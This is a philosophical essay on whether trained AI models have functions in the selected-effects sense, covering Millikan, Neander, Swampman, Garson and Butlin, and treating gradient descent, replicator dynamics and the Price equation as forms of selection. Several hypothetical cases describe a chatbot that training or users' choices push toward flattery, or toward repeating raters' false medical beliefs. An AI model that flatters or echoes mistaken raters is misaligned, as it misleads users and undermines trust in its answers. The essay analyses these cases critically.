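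The formula still counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a crack in a shed wall lets in wasps, and the wasps drive away anyone who comes to fill it. Both clauses of the formula hold, since the crack is there because it lets in wasps, and the wasps come in because the crack is there. But nobody thinks the crack is for letting in wasps. Boorse raised counterexamples of this sort against Wright. The formula also has trouble with things that fail to perform their function. A heart that has never pumped is still for pumping, but it can't be there because *it* pumps.

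Ruth Millikan's version deals with both problems by defining function through ancestry. An item has a function if it descends by copying from earlier, similar items, and if selection at some point favoured those items for something they could do. The crack has no function because it has no ancestors, while the heart that never pumped has one because many of its ancestors did pump. Karen Neander's 1991 definition covers only physiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes it in full. In outline, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

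The ancestors of penguins used their forelimbs to fly, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Selection can be recent even if a trait hasn't changed for a long time, because selection may still be removing harmful mutations.

### Whether a selected thing can malfunction

Millikan thinks only a historical theory can explain malfunction, because a theory that bases function on what a thing can do now can't assign a function to a thing that can't perform it. Paul Sheldon Davies replied in 2000 that historical theories can't explain malfunction either. Sullivan-Bissett sets out his argument and tries to answer it in *Malfunction Defended* (2017).

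Davies illustrates the problem with the peppered moth. Before 1850, the tree trunks around Manchester were covered in pale lichen, and 99% of the moths had light wings, which hid them from birds. Soot then killed the lichen and darkened the trunks, and by the end of the century 99% of the moths had dark wings. Davies asks which type of thing acquired a function. She argues that it must be dark wings, the successful variant, because the broader type, moth wings of any colour, includes the light wings that selection was eliminating. But then a wing that fails to turn dark isn't a member of the type and doesn't have its function. In general, anything that lacks the favoured property is outside the class of things that are supposed to have it, so nothing can malfunction.

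Sullivan-Bissett first limits the damage. Even if an item has to start out with the favoured property, Davies gives no reason why it must keep it. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then stopped is still a heart, and it malfunctions. That leaves defects present from the beginning, and for these she revises the theory. On her account, an item has the function of doing F if it meets two conditions:

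(a) it has one of a certain set of structural properties, and

(b) it descends from at least one item that had a property from the same set, could do F, and was selected because it did F.

The set in (a) is broad enough to include defective members. In Holt-Oram syndrome, mutations in a single gene often cause a defect in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The organ still develops roughly as working hearts do, so it is a defective heart. A shapeless lump of tissue departs too far from normal development to be a heart of any kind. Sullivan-Bissett admits that the boundary is vague, but there may be no sharp boundary in nature.

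The revision matters more for trained models than for hearts, because most of a model's faults are there from the beginning. The weights of the hospital's message tool had not changed between its installation and the night of the missed message. If a disk error had scrambled some of them, and the tool had then begun to miss messages from intensive care, that could count as a malfunction even under the unrevised theory. But suppose the developer's computer had crashed near the end of training, and the tool had missed one intensive-care message in five from its first day. This could count as a malfunction only if the theory included something like condition (a), perhaps that the same program produced the tool from the same archive, and that the tool closely resembles versions that worked.

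The ward's message is different again. Millikan herself came to doubt that there is much malfunction in nature. When an item fails to perform its function, she thinks, the usual reason is that conditions differ from those in which its ancestors succeeded. If training favoured flagging messages from intensive care, then a message from a ward was outside the conditions in which the tool's earlier versions had succeeded, and nothing in the tool was broken. (The archive fits more than one account of what training favoured, which is a difficulty in its own right.)

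### Living artefacts

Hearts have a biological ancestry that forks lack. Eaton links the two through living artefacts, which are organisms that people have shaped by selective breeding. Breeders developed the Basset Hound to track small game, and its long ears trap scent near its nose, though they also reduce the flow of air and invite infection. Few Americans hunt with Bassets now, but breeders still select for long ears because buyers find them cute, so the same ears now have a different function.

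Eaton thinks ordinary artefacts get their functions in the same way. The first forks had two widely spaced tines, to hold meat still for carving. Later forks had three and then four tines, which carry food to the mouth better. People kept and copied the versions that served them, and dropped the others. After Edison, manufacturers tried phonograph discs of hard rubber, shellac and celluloid before settling on vinyl, keeping whatever made music at home sound better or cost less. On this view, a version succeeds if some members of a society value what it does, whether or not its maker intended that effect.

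Eaton acknowledges that artefacts don't reproduce by themselves and have no genes, and that breeders and manufacturers plan many of their variations, whereas mutations are random. She argues that planning only speeds up the process. But planning does make intentions part of the history. A breeder selects long ears because she wants a dog that can follow a scent. Eaton can allow this, because the ears get their function from breeders having kept them for what they did. A breeder's hopes for a trait that never worked would not give it a function.

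A trained model has two selection histories. Companies develop several versions, release one and withdraw it when customers prefer another, much as they did with phonographs. But before anyone buys the model, training has already adjusted its weights many thousands of times according to their effects, a kind of selection that forks don't go through.

### What training favours

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Configurations that reduce errors tend to persist, as biological traits that aid survival do. They acknowledge that mutations are random while a training program moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, but they think this difference doesn't matter, because evolution and training both have a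 clear goal and allow a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. It is disputed whether these similarities are enough to make training a kind of selection.

A part's function should be its particular way of helping, so a mechanism in a trained model should have a more specific function than lowering the loss, just as a heart has a more specific function than aiding survival. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a possible example in a language model, from an experiment by Li and colleagues. The researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They trained a simpler program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the internal activity so that a square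 changed colour, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model therefore tracks the state of the board and uses it to predict moves. If training strengthened this mechanism because it improved the predictions, then tracking the board is its function on the selected-effects theory.

Another of their examples shows why recent selection matters. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Early in training, the network memorised its training sums but did badly on new ones. After thousands of passes through the data, it had learned a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and rotating. It then lost the parts that stored the memorised sums. If such a part had survived unused, the recent-history version of the theory would say it had lost its original function, like the forelimb that once served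 for flight.

### What a language model's history supports

Goldstein and Levinstein want to show that language models represent the world. They draw on teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a state represents in terms of its function. A toad has a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Toads with that state caught more flies, so natural selection favoured it, and on one such theory it represents small, dark, moving things. By the same reasoning, a language model predicts the next word of a physics textbook better if it has states that track physical facts, so training will favour those states.

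*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the selection-history framework but rejects the conclusion that language models represent the world. It argues that the internal features of a pretrained model represent only statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in their texts and their ratings of the model's answers, rather than towards the world itself. It also argues that a system can understand things without its states being directed at the world, so it does not conclude that models are incompetent.

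The disagreement is about which link in a causal chain training responded to. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes what training responds to at each stage. In pretraining, the weights change according to how probable a word is after the words before it, and the truth of the resulting sentence makes no separate difference. In fine-tuning, people may rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, and training then discourages inappropriate answers *because* they are inappropriate. On a historical theory, the two stages therefore give the model different tasks.

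Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that training can give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), one of their suggestions is that a model fine-tuned on answers people have labelled as true may acquire a function that involves the world, because it has to make its output match the facts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that this training history is connected to the world through the human raters. Frogs that misjudged flies went hungry, whereas a language model's mistakes only led to low scores from people who knew, or thought they knew, the answer.

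Suppose everyone who rated a medical chatbot believed that antibiotics cure colds, so training favoured answers that recommended them. When the chatbot recommends antibiotics to a patient with a cold, it is working properly if its function is to say what the raters accepted, but not if its function is to say what is true. The training history seems to support the function of saying what the raters accepted, because true answers about colds never did better than false ones. The case for truth is stronger where the raters were mostly right, but it is still hard to see what in the history could distinguish "true" from "what careful raters take to be true".

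### Traces of the training task

If selection history matters, models' errors should show traces of it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict likely text should do better on a task when the right answer is likely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. One of their tests used a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded messages far more reliably when the solution was a probable sequence of words than when it was an improbable one.

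In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on unusual variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the right answer was probable text. These results are old for this field and don't show how strong the effect is in 2026 models. A selected-effects theorist should expect it to weaken as developers devote more effort to later training that rewards correct answers, just as penguins retain only faint traces of flight.

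The cipher results are good evidence that the training task explains a model's errors, but not that it determines what counts as an error. McCoy and colleagues use the standard of the person who asked, marking an answer wrong if it isn't the decoded message. The standard of pretraining alone is different, because giving a fluent, probable sentence in place of an odd one is close to what that process favoured.

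### Inventions and amulets

If function comes from selection history, Sundback's first zipper seems to have had no function, because it had no ancestors. Eaton replies that inventions are never as new as they look. Some twenty years before Edison's phonograph, a Frenchman had built a machine that recorded sound but couldn't play it back, and another, Charles Cros, had a machine that did both a few months before Edison's patent. These machines give the phonograph ancestors, but they don't explain how the first machine that played back a sound could have had that function, since nobody can have selected earlier machines for doing it. Sullivan-Bissett's conditions likewise imply that the first instance of a biological trait lacks a function and only its descendants have one. Millikan avoids this problem by letting a new item derive a function from whatever produced it.

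Unlike the first zipper, the first model to sort hospital messages would already have had a long history of selection when the developer switched it on, because training had strengthened some of its responses and weakened others. The problem returns when a model does something new without any change to its weights. For example, someone might invent a format for shift reports, describe it to a language model with two examples, and ask it to convert a third report. Training never favoured producing that format, but it did favour following examples, and perhaps the new task inherits its function from that.

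Phantom functions, which an artifact is meant to perform but cannot, are harder for selection theories to accommodate. No nazar amulet has ever kept off the evil eye, so nobody can have selected nazars for doing so. A selection theorist can say that people kept making them because they comfort the wearer, and that comfort is their real function. This may correctly explain why people kept making nazars, but it implies that the wearers are wrong about what their amulets are for.

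The predictor of staff illness raises the same problem. Even if the wording of messages carries no information about future illness, the archive will contain accidental patterns, and training can lower the loss by fitting them. The predictor's function would then be to reproduce those patterns, and it would perform that function very well. A hospital that paid for forecasts could obviously complain, but its complaint would be based on what the developer promised. The theorist can consistently reply that the developer made a false claim about the predictor's function, but then the standard the hospital cares about comes from something other than the history of training.

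### Swampman and the accidental model

In a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987, lightning strikes a man and a dead tree in a swamp, destroying the man and turning the tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks to the man's friends. His heart pumps blood, but it has no ancestors. The selected-effects theory therefore implies that pumping is not its function and that it wouldn't malfunction if it stopped, which many people find absurd.

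The Swampman case has an AI version. Suppose a developer trains a model to flag urgent messages, and a program that writes random numbers into a file happens to produce exactly the same weights. With a million 16-bit weights, the chance of this is one in 2^16,000,000, but it isn't zero. The two models flag the same messages, and the same disk error would ruin both in the same way. On the selected-effects theory, only the trained model would then malfunction, even though an engineer could find no difference between the two.

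A copy of a trained model descends from it and inherits its history, so only an accident could create a system with no history of selection. For this reason, some theorists don't worry about such cases. The essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, from the online forum LessWrong, reports a defence by the philosopher David Papineau, who compares the theory to the claim that water is H2O. Imagining another liquid that behaves exactly like water doesn't refute that claim. In the same way, a theory about what functions are in the actual world doesn't have to fit every imaginary case. This defence suits Millikan, who says she is not analysing the ordinary concept of function. It suits Neander less well, since she presents her definition as an analysis of the concept that biologists use.

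Eaton offers some further support by imagining an archaeologist from Mars who finds two objects in distant places, so alike that no analysis can tell them apart. Their shape and chemistry rule out some functions, such as being trousers or tyres, but don't determine what either one is for, because the objects might have come from different practices. If identical objects can have different functions, then structure alone doesn't fix function, and neither do a model's weights. But the archaeologist's objects each have a history of use. The accidental model has none, and it is harder to accept that it has no function at all.

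The accidental model might not lack a function for long. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* suggests that Swampman's thoughts could acquire meaning as he looks around and his brain corrects them. The accidental model can't do this by itself, because its weights are fixed. But if a hospital tried it alongside other tools and kept it because it flagged urgent messages, it would begin to have the kind of history Eaton describes.

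### A mechanical answer

In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, another LessWrong piece, Ramana, Steve and John look for an account of function that doesn't depend on history. Ramana accepts that evolution explains how hearts came to exist, but he wants to know what about a heart's physical arrangement gives it the function of pumping. He thinks evolution is a distraction from this question, because Swampman's heart pumps too and so must have the same feature.

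John proposes an answer in terms of compression. Take a full description of an object and look for the shortest computer program that would generate it. Sometimes that program will have the form

find the x that maximises objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

John says that if a program of this form is much shorter than any other, the object is well modelled as optimised for that objective, whatever its origin. He applies this to Steve's example of driftwood pieces that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Describing each piece separately would take a long time, but the phrase "pieces that fit together into a sphere" conveys most of the same information. The weights of a Go-playing network are another example. Instead of sending every weight, one could send the network's size, the loss and the training method, plus a correction for the random starting point.

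This view gives the accidental model the same function as its trained twin. It also allows for some failure, since an object can be well modelled as optimised for a task it sometimes gets wrong. However, *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes historical optimisation from structural optimisation, where only the present form matters, and points out that the structural kind lets chance create meaning. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas has spelled out "1+1=2", and on the structural view that means something. How short a program is also depends on what its reader already knows, as John and Ramana both acknowledge, so two observers may assign the same object different functions. Ramana also accepts that a hammer always had the function of a doorstop, which makes it harder to distinguish what a thing is for from what it could be made to do.

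For a trained model, the two approaches may not differ much in practice. The most compact description of the message tool's weights is probably "what this training program produces from this archive with this loss", which is a summary of the tool's history. That description covers the nurses' marks but not the contract, so the mechanical approach would not show that the tool is for urgent messages from anywhere. The approach is more useful when an investigator finds a model without records and has to work out what its training favoured.

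### Why the past should bind anyone

Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors to reproduce, and sexual desire is presumably one of them. People who use contraception aren't mistaken about what desire is for, and hardly anyone would say they ought to want more children because desire was selected for reproduction. If selection history doesn't determine what people ought to want, it isn't clear why a model's selection history should determine what its users, its developer or, if it has goals of its own, the model ought to want.

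Defenders of the theory reply that they never claimed that something's function determines what anyone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who use functions to explain mental content treat functional norms as descriptive. Saying that a pineal gland is supposed to secrete melatonin reports a fact about glands, and any conclusion about what someone ought to do needs a further premise. John makes a similar point in the dialogue. The spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 presumably has the function of getting the virus into cells, but nobody is obliged to want it to succeed.

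This answers the objection for biology, because a physiologist who calls a gland defective is only classifying it. But people who say that a chatbot has learned the wrong objective usually also want somebody to change it. Suppose raters preferred flattering answers and training strengthened flattery. According to the selected-effects theory, flattering would then be the chatbot's function, and it would be malfunctioning if it stopped. The developer would be right to ignore this and retrain the model, just as a couple is right to ignore what natural selection favoured.

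Artificial selection, unlike natural selection, is guided by someone's purposes, but this difference does not give selection history any authority of its own. Somebody chose the message tool's archive and loss function for reasons, and those reasons might well give the developer an obligation to the hospital. They would create the same obligation if the developer had written the tool by hand, so any such obligation comes from the reasons rather than the history of selection.

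## Whether gradient descent counts as selection

The selected-effects theory applies to a trained model only if training is a kind of selection, and gradient descent doesn't look much like natural selection. Antelopes in a herd differ by chance, and those that outrun the lions leave more offspring, which inherit their speed. In training there is usually one model, and it has no offspring. The training program also calculates which way to move each weight instead of relying on chance variation. Goldstein and Levinstein set the missing randomness aside because both processes have a goal. But a potter who keeps correcting the wall of a pot also has a goal, and nobody would call her corrections selection.

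### Differential retention

The philosopher Justin Garson proposed a version of the theory that doesn't require reproduction. On his account, an item's function is whatever led items of its kind to reproduce or persist more than others in the same population. He had in mind synapses, the connections between nerve cells. They don't reproduce, but the brain keeps some and loses others according to what they do, which Garson calls differential retention.

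Garson's requirement of a population excludes cases like pebbles on a beach. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones, but their hardness has no function. Garson says the pebbles don't form a population in the relevant sense, because one pebble's survival doesn't affect another's chances.

Ordinary training does not count as selection if the population has to consist of whole models, but parts of a model are better candidates. In the network that learned clock arithmetic, for example, the general method outlasted the memorised sums. The two also affected each other's chances of lasting, because once one mechanism gives the right answer, there is little error left for the other to reduce. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the weights of a part that contributes nothing shrink towards zero.

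Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts this kind of retention as a source of functions. He writes that training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of function because both let complex systems bring about outcomes reliably. Butlin admits that the analogy between the two processes is imperfect.

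### Two behaviours competing for probability

Behaviours can also form a population, and for them the comparison with natural selection can be exact. Suppose a chatbot that receives a vague request either asks a clarifying question or answers at once. It asks with probability p. Biologists describe how selection changes the share of a type with the replicator equation:

rate of change of p = p(r − r̄)

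Here r is the reward for asking and r̄ is the average reward over both behaviours. A behaviour's probability rises if its reward is above average, and rises faster if the behaviour is already common. Unlike pebbles, the two behaviours compete, because their probabilities add up to 1.

Let p be 0.2, and let the reward be 1 for asking and 0 for answering at once. The average reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so p grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.

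Now suppose that a training program changes p instead. The chatbot's policy, the rule that sets the probabilities of its behaviours, gives asking a score a and answering a score b. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Only the gap between the scores matters. A small increase in the gap raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. If r₁ is the reward for asking and r₂ the reward for answering, the average reward is r₂ + p(r₁ − r₂), and so

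slope of the average reward with respect to the gap = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

Natural gradient ascent divides this slope by a measure of how strongly the probabilities respond to the gap. For this policy, the measure is also p(1 − p). The gap therefore grows at rate r₁ − r₂, so p grows at rate p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂). Because r₁ − r̄ equals (1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), this is again the replicator equation, with the same rate of 0.16.

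Plain gradient ascent moves each score at a rate equal to the slope of the average reward with respect to that score, without dividing by anything. The slope is 0.16 for asking and −0.16 for answering, so the gap between the scores grows at 0.32, and p grows at 0.16 × 0.32 = 0.0512. The direction is the same as the replicator's, but the speed is about a third. In general the speed is 2p(1 − p) times the replicator's, so plain gradient ascent is much slower for rare behaviours, about fifty times slower at p = 0.01.

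With three behaviours, plain gradient ascent and the replicator equation can even change a behaviour's probability in opposite directions. Suppose the behaviours have probabilities 0.01, 0.60 and 0.39, and rewards 0.9, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.609, so the rare behaviour has an above-average reward, and under the replicator equation its probability grows at a rate of about 0.003. Under plain gradient ascent its probability shrinks at a rate of about 0.0005, because the score of the most common behaviour rises so much faster that it takes probability from both of the others. So plain gradient ascent on this kind of policy only resembles the replicator dynamics that natural gradient ascent follows exactly.

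### Weights that serve several behaviours

The calculation gives each behaviour its own score, but a neural network computes all its scores, for every request, from the same weights. An update that strengthens one behaviour can therefore also change unrelated ones.

To see how, suppose the chatbot receives vague requests about both tax and cooking. For each subject, the gap between asking and answering is the sum of a weight for that subject and a weight that both subjects share. The chatbot asks with probability 0.2 for both subjects, and the developer rewards asking only when the request is about tax. Plain gradient ascent raises the tax weight and the shared weight at a rate of 0.16 each. The probability of asking about tax then grows at a rate of 0.0512, as before. The probability of asking about cooking also grows, at 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256, although the developer has never rewarded a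 question about cooking.

Real models show a similar entanglement. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 small random changes to the weights of trained language models and scored the altered models on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. The changes that most improved one task tended to hurt others, and this specialisation was stronger in larger models. The experiment shows that tasks as different as mathematics and chemistry depend on the same weights. Because the changes were random, it doesn't measure how much damage a typical training step does.

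In biology, too, one gene can affect several traits. Selected-effects theorists accept that natural selection still occurs in such cases, but they say that traits which merely came along with the favoured ones have no function. The chatbot's habit of asking about cooking would be such a trait. Training can therefore be selection even though behaviours share weights, but the sharing allows a behaviour to survive training, and even grow stronger, without having the function of doing what it does.

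### Trying changes and calculating them

One remaining difference is that mutations are random while weight updates are not. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that this difference can disappear. In the simplest version of its procedure, a program adds a small random number to every weight of a network and keeps the changes only if the loss doesn't rise. As the changes get smaller, the average path of many runs approaches that of a form of gradient descent in which step length doesn't depend on the slope's steepness. If the program also sometimes accepts changes that raise the loss, less often the larger the rise, the average path is that of ordinary gradient descent.

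The proof covers networks of any design, but only in the limit of vanishingly small random changes. Whitelam and colleagues checked it on two small networks that learned to reproduce a sine curve, averaging 1,000 runs for the one with 90 weights and 100 runs for the one with 7,489. The averages stayed close to gradient descent, but no longer matched it when the random changes were larger.

The procedure needs no population beyond one network and its latest variant, so it weakens the objection about population size as well as the one about randomness. But even if the random procedure and gradient descent produce the same result, they do so differently. In the random procedure, the altered network runs on the examples and is kept because of how well it performed. In gradient descent, the program calculates what a change would do and makes it without testing it first. One could object that such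 a change is there because of its predicted effect, whereas a selected trait is there because of its actual effect.

The objection is right about where each change comes from, but later training tests the changes. If a change raises the loss on later examples, the gradient will usually push the weight back. A mechanism still in place after many thousands of steps has survived many occasions on which training could have removed it. It has therefore been retained because of its actual effects, as a breeder's planned variations are.

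A developer can even replace the calculated steps with trial and error in the later stages of training. Gan and Isola tested a method called RandOpt, which makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a pretrained language model, scores each on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 or so, and has them vote on the answer to each new question. In models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning that used the same amount of computation in training. The comparison is somewhat tilted in RandOpt's favor, because voting multiplies the computation needed for each answer and some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. RandOpt also works only near weights that gradient descent has already made good, since nobody could find a working language model by guessing all of its weights at random. Still, testing random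 variants and keeping the best is selection by any definition. If RandOpt can do much the same job as reinforcement learning, it would be odd for only one of the two methods to give a model functions.

### Guess and check

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained small image classifiers by a method they call guess and check. They drew every weight at random, discarded the network unless it got all the training examples right, and tried again. The networks had more than 10,000 weights, and each had to distinguish two kinds of image using between 2 and 32 training examples. A network of that size can get every training example right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks that passed did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent.

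That result holds only if one compares networks with equal loss. Chiang and colleagues note in their slides that gradient descent would otherwise do much better, because most of the networks that random guessing finds have higher losses. Guess and check is impractical for larger training sets, so for those they used methods that search near the best network found so far. They say these tests don't directly support their explanation that good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights than bad ones.

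Guess and check is plainly selection, but each network was tested on at most 32 images, so something else must explain why the networks that passed also did well on thousands of others. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the way networks turn weights into behaviour, since random weights in ordinary networks mostly produce simple functions. The result held under a different loss function, but not in an architecture built without that bias towards simplicity. Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a related theorem in *Deep lifts*. Suppose a small network could explain the data, and a larger one is drawn at random from all those that fit the examples. With enough examples, the larger network will probably do well on new data too, because there are so many ways to build the small network into a larger one. Nobody could carry out such a draw in practice, so the theorem describes networks in general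 rather than a usable training method.

These results limit what selection history can explain. If nearly every network that fits the hospital's archive would treat a new kind of message in the same way, training did not favour that treatment over an alternative. A biologist would be similarly careful about claiming that selection favoured a trait that every available variant shared. The selected-effects theorist therefore has a stronger reason to say that a model is supposed to get its training examples right than to say that it is supposed to handle new cases as it does.

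### One equation for selection and learning

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating and many other procedures from a single identity, which biologists know as the Price equation. It divides any change in a population's average into two sums:

change in average = sum of (change in share × old value) + sum of (new share × change in value)

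The first sum covers change due to some variants becoming more common, and the second covers change in the variants themselves. In a herd of antelopes, the average speed can rise because fast antelopes leave more offspring, or because all the antelopes get into better shape.

Frank says that his law is a way of writing change down, not an empirical hypothesis, so the fact that it covers both training and natural selection does not show that they are the same thing. It also covers Newton's method, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve, and few people would say that Newton's method gives anything a function.

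The equation is more useful for showing how much the result depends on the choice of population. If the population is a single model, its share is 1 before and after every update, so the first sum is zero and all of training counts as change in the variant itself. Frank applies his law to single models by letting a population shrink towards a point, where a measure of curvature replaces the population's variation. If the population consists of the chatbot's two behaviours, the whole change falls in the first sum, because asking and answering stay the same and only their shares change. The arithmetic is correct either way, so it can't settle which population a theory of function should use.

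### Correction and reward

The chatbot in the example learned from rewards (reinforcement learning), while the hospital's message tool learned from labels that gave the right answer (supervised learning). This difference affects how closely training resembles selection among behaviours. The chatbot can be rewarded for asking only when it asks, which at first is one time in five. The label "ask" affects training on every example, even if the chatbot would never have asked by itself. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, gradient descent raises p, the probability of asking, at a rate of 0.256, five times the 0.0512 of plain gradient ascent on reward. A label can favour a behaviour that has never occurred, which natural selection can't do, and in this respect supervised learning is more like the potter's corrections. Within the network, though, both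 kinds of training keep mechanisms that help and change those that don't.

Butlin argues that supervised learning and reinforcement learning can both give functions to parts of a system, but only reinforcement learning also gives the whole system goals. He contrasts AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games. AlexNet's answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next, and its training corrects each answer separately. DQN's moves change the state of the game, and its training depends on what those changes lead to.

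The mechanism is an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each move. After every move, the program adjusts the estimate by an amount proportional to

reward now + discount × estimate for the best next move − estimate for this move

Suppose picking up a key earns no points, but the key opens a door, and the estimate for going through the door is 10 points. If the estimate for picking up the key is 2 and the discount is 0.9, the sum is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate for picking up the key goes up. DQN learns to pick up keys because of what they make possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he holds that a system has goals only if its learning was sensitive to such effects.

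Under Butlin's test, a program that learns which slot machine pays best generally has no goals, even though it learns from reward, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A network trained by supervised learning to copy DQN's every move would have no goals either. Nor does a language model trained only to predict the next word, because its outputs in training never affect its later inputs. Butlin leaves room for models with further training. When a developer rewards a model for whole answers or long tasks, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the entire sequence, so such a model seems to pass his test.

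Anyone who was bothered by Swampman will also be bothered by the copy, since two systems that make the same moves differ in whether they have goals. Butlin accepts this because he thinks agency depends on history. One can doubt that conclusion and still accept what he says about standards. Each of AlexNet's answers is right or wrong by itself, but a move by DQN that loses points may be what it is supposed to do, and an observer has to follow the rest of the game to find out.

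### Several selection processes at once

Weight updates are only the innermost of several selection processes behind a commercial product. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and choose one to develop further or release. They may then show different versions to different groups of users and keep the one that performs best. Finally, customers choose among different companies' products.

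| Process | What competes | Typical criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Behaviours and internal mechanisms of one model | Loss or reward on training examples |
| Choice of checkpoint | Saved copies of the model | Scores on tests kept out of training |
| Live comparison tests | Versions shown to different users | Whether users return, pay or give good ratings |
| Survival in the market | Products of different companies | Sales and renewals |

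Each process can select only among the variants that earlier ones supply, and their criteria can conflict. Suppose two versions of a chatbot have equal numbers of users. One flatters in 10% of its replies and the other in 30%, so the average user meets flattery in 20% of replies. Over the next few months, users move to the more flattering version until it has three quarters of them, while further training against flattery lowers the rate in both versions by 5 percentage points. The average is still 20% (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25%) because the two effects cancel. In the Price equation, one sum gives the 5-point rise from users' choices and the other gives the 5-point fall from training.

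Users' choices favoured flattery and training opposed it, so anyone who asks whether "the selection history" favoured it needs to say which process they mean. Biologists face the same problem with certain genes in mice and fruit flies. These genes get into more than half of a male's working sperm by disabling the sperm that lack them. Selection among genes favours this, but selection among animals often works against it because it can make males less fertile. A biologist can describe both processes without deciding which one gives the gene its real function.

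A selected-effects theorist can likewise say that the chatbot's flattery has a function in the competition for users but none in training. The two claims are consistent, but a developer needs a single standard to decide whether a flattering reply is a malfunction, and the two histories support different standards.

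## What training selected for when several objectives fit the data

Even when there is only one selection process, people can describe what it favoured in several ways. Training strengthened the hospital tool's tendency to flag messages from intensive care, and nearly all of those were urgent. So we can say that training favoured flagging urgent messages, or that it favoured flagging messages from intensive care. Both descriptions fit the archive, but whether the tool did what it was supposed to do on the night of the missed message depends on which one we use.

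### The frog and the sieve

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, and so catches flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked which of the two, flies or small, dark, moving things, the frog's visual system is supposed to detect. For the sake of argument, he assumed that in the frog's surroundings all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Snapping would then have been equally useful to the frog's ancestors under either description. But if someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, the system has made a mistake only if it is supposed to detect flies.

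The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* settles some of these cases. His example is a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through a series of sieves when a child shakes it. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection of green balls but selection for smallness, because the balls get through on account of their size and would still do so if they were painted red.

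Both properties mattered in the frog's case, because a fly's colour and movement set off the tongue and its food value kept the frog alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a longer causal chain. In a population of antelopes, a new form of haemoglobin increases oxygen uptake, which lets the animals move to higher ground, where richer pasture improves their health and chances of reproducing. Natural selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so each could be considered its function.

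Neander and Millikan disagree about what the frog's visual state represents. Neander concludes that it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't detect food value and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity no frog ever had. Millikan asks what had to be there for snapping to feed the frog's ancestors, and concludes that the state represents frog food.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to challenge Millikan's view. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's view, the kimu's inner state means that there are no snorf nearby. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will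 run to it. Pietroski thinks it obvious that they are looking for red and have no thoughts about snorf.

### Two rewards and one training run

For a trained system, one can state the problem exactly. A reward function R gives a number to every step, depending on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program runs the system for a while and then makes this update:

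new weights = old weights + step size × sum over all steps of (total reward from that step on × slope of the log-probability of the action taken)

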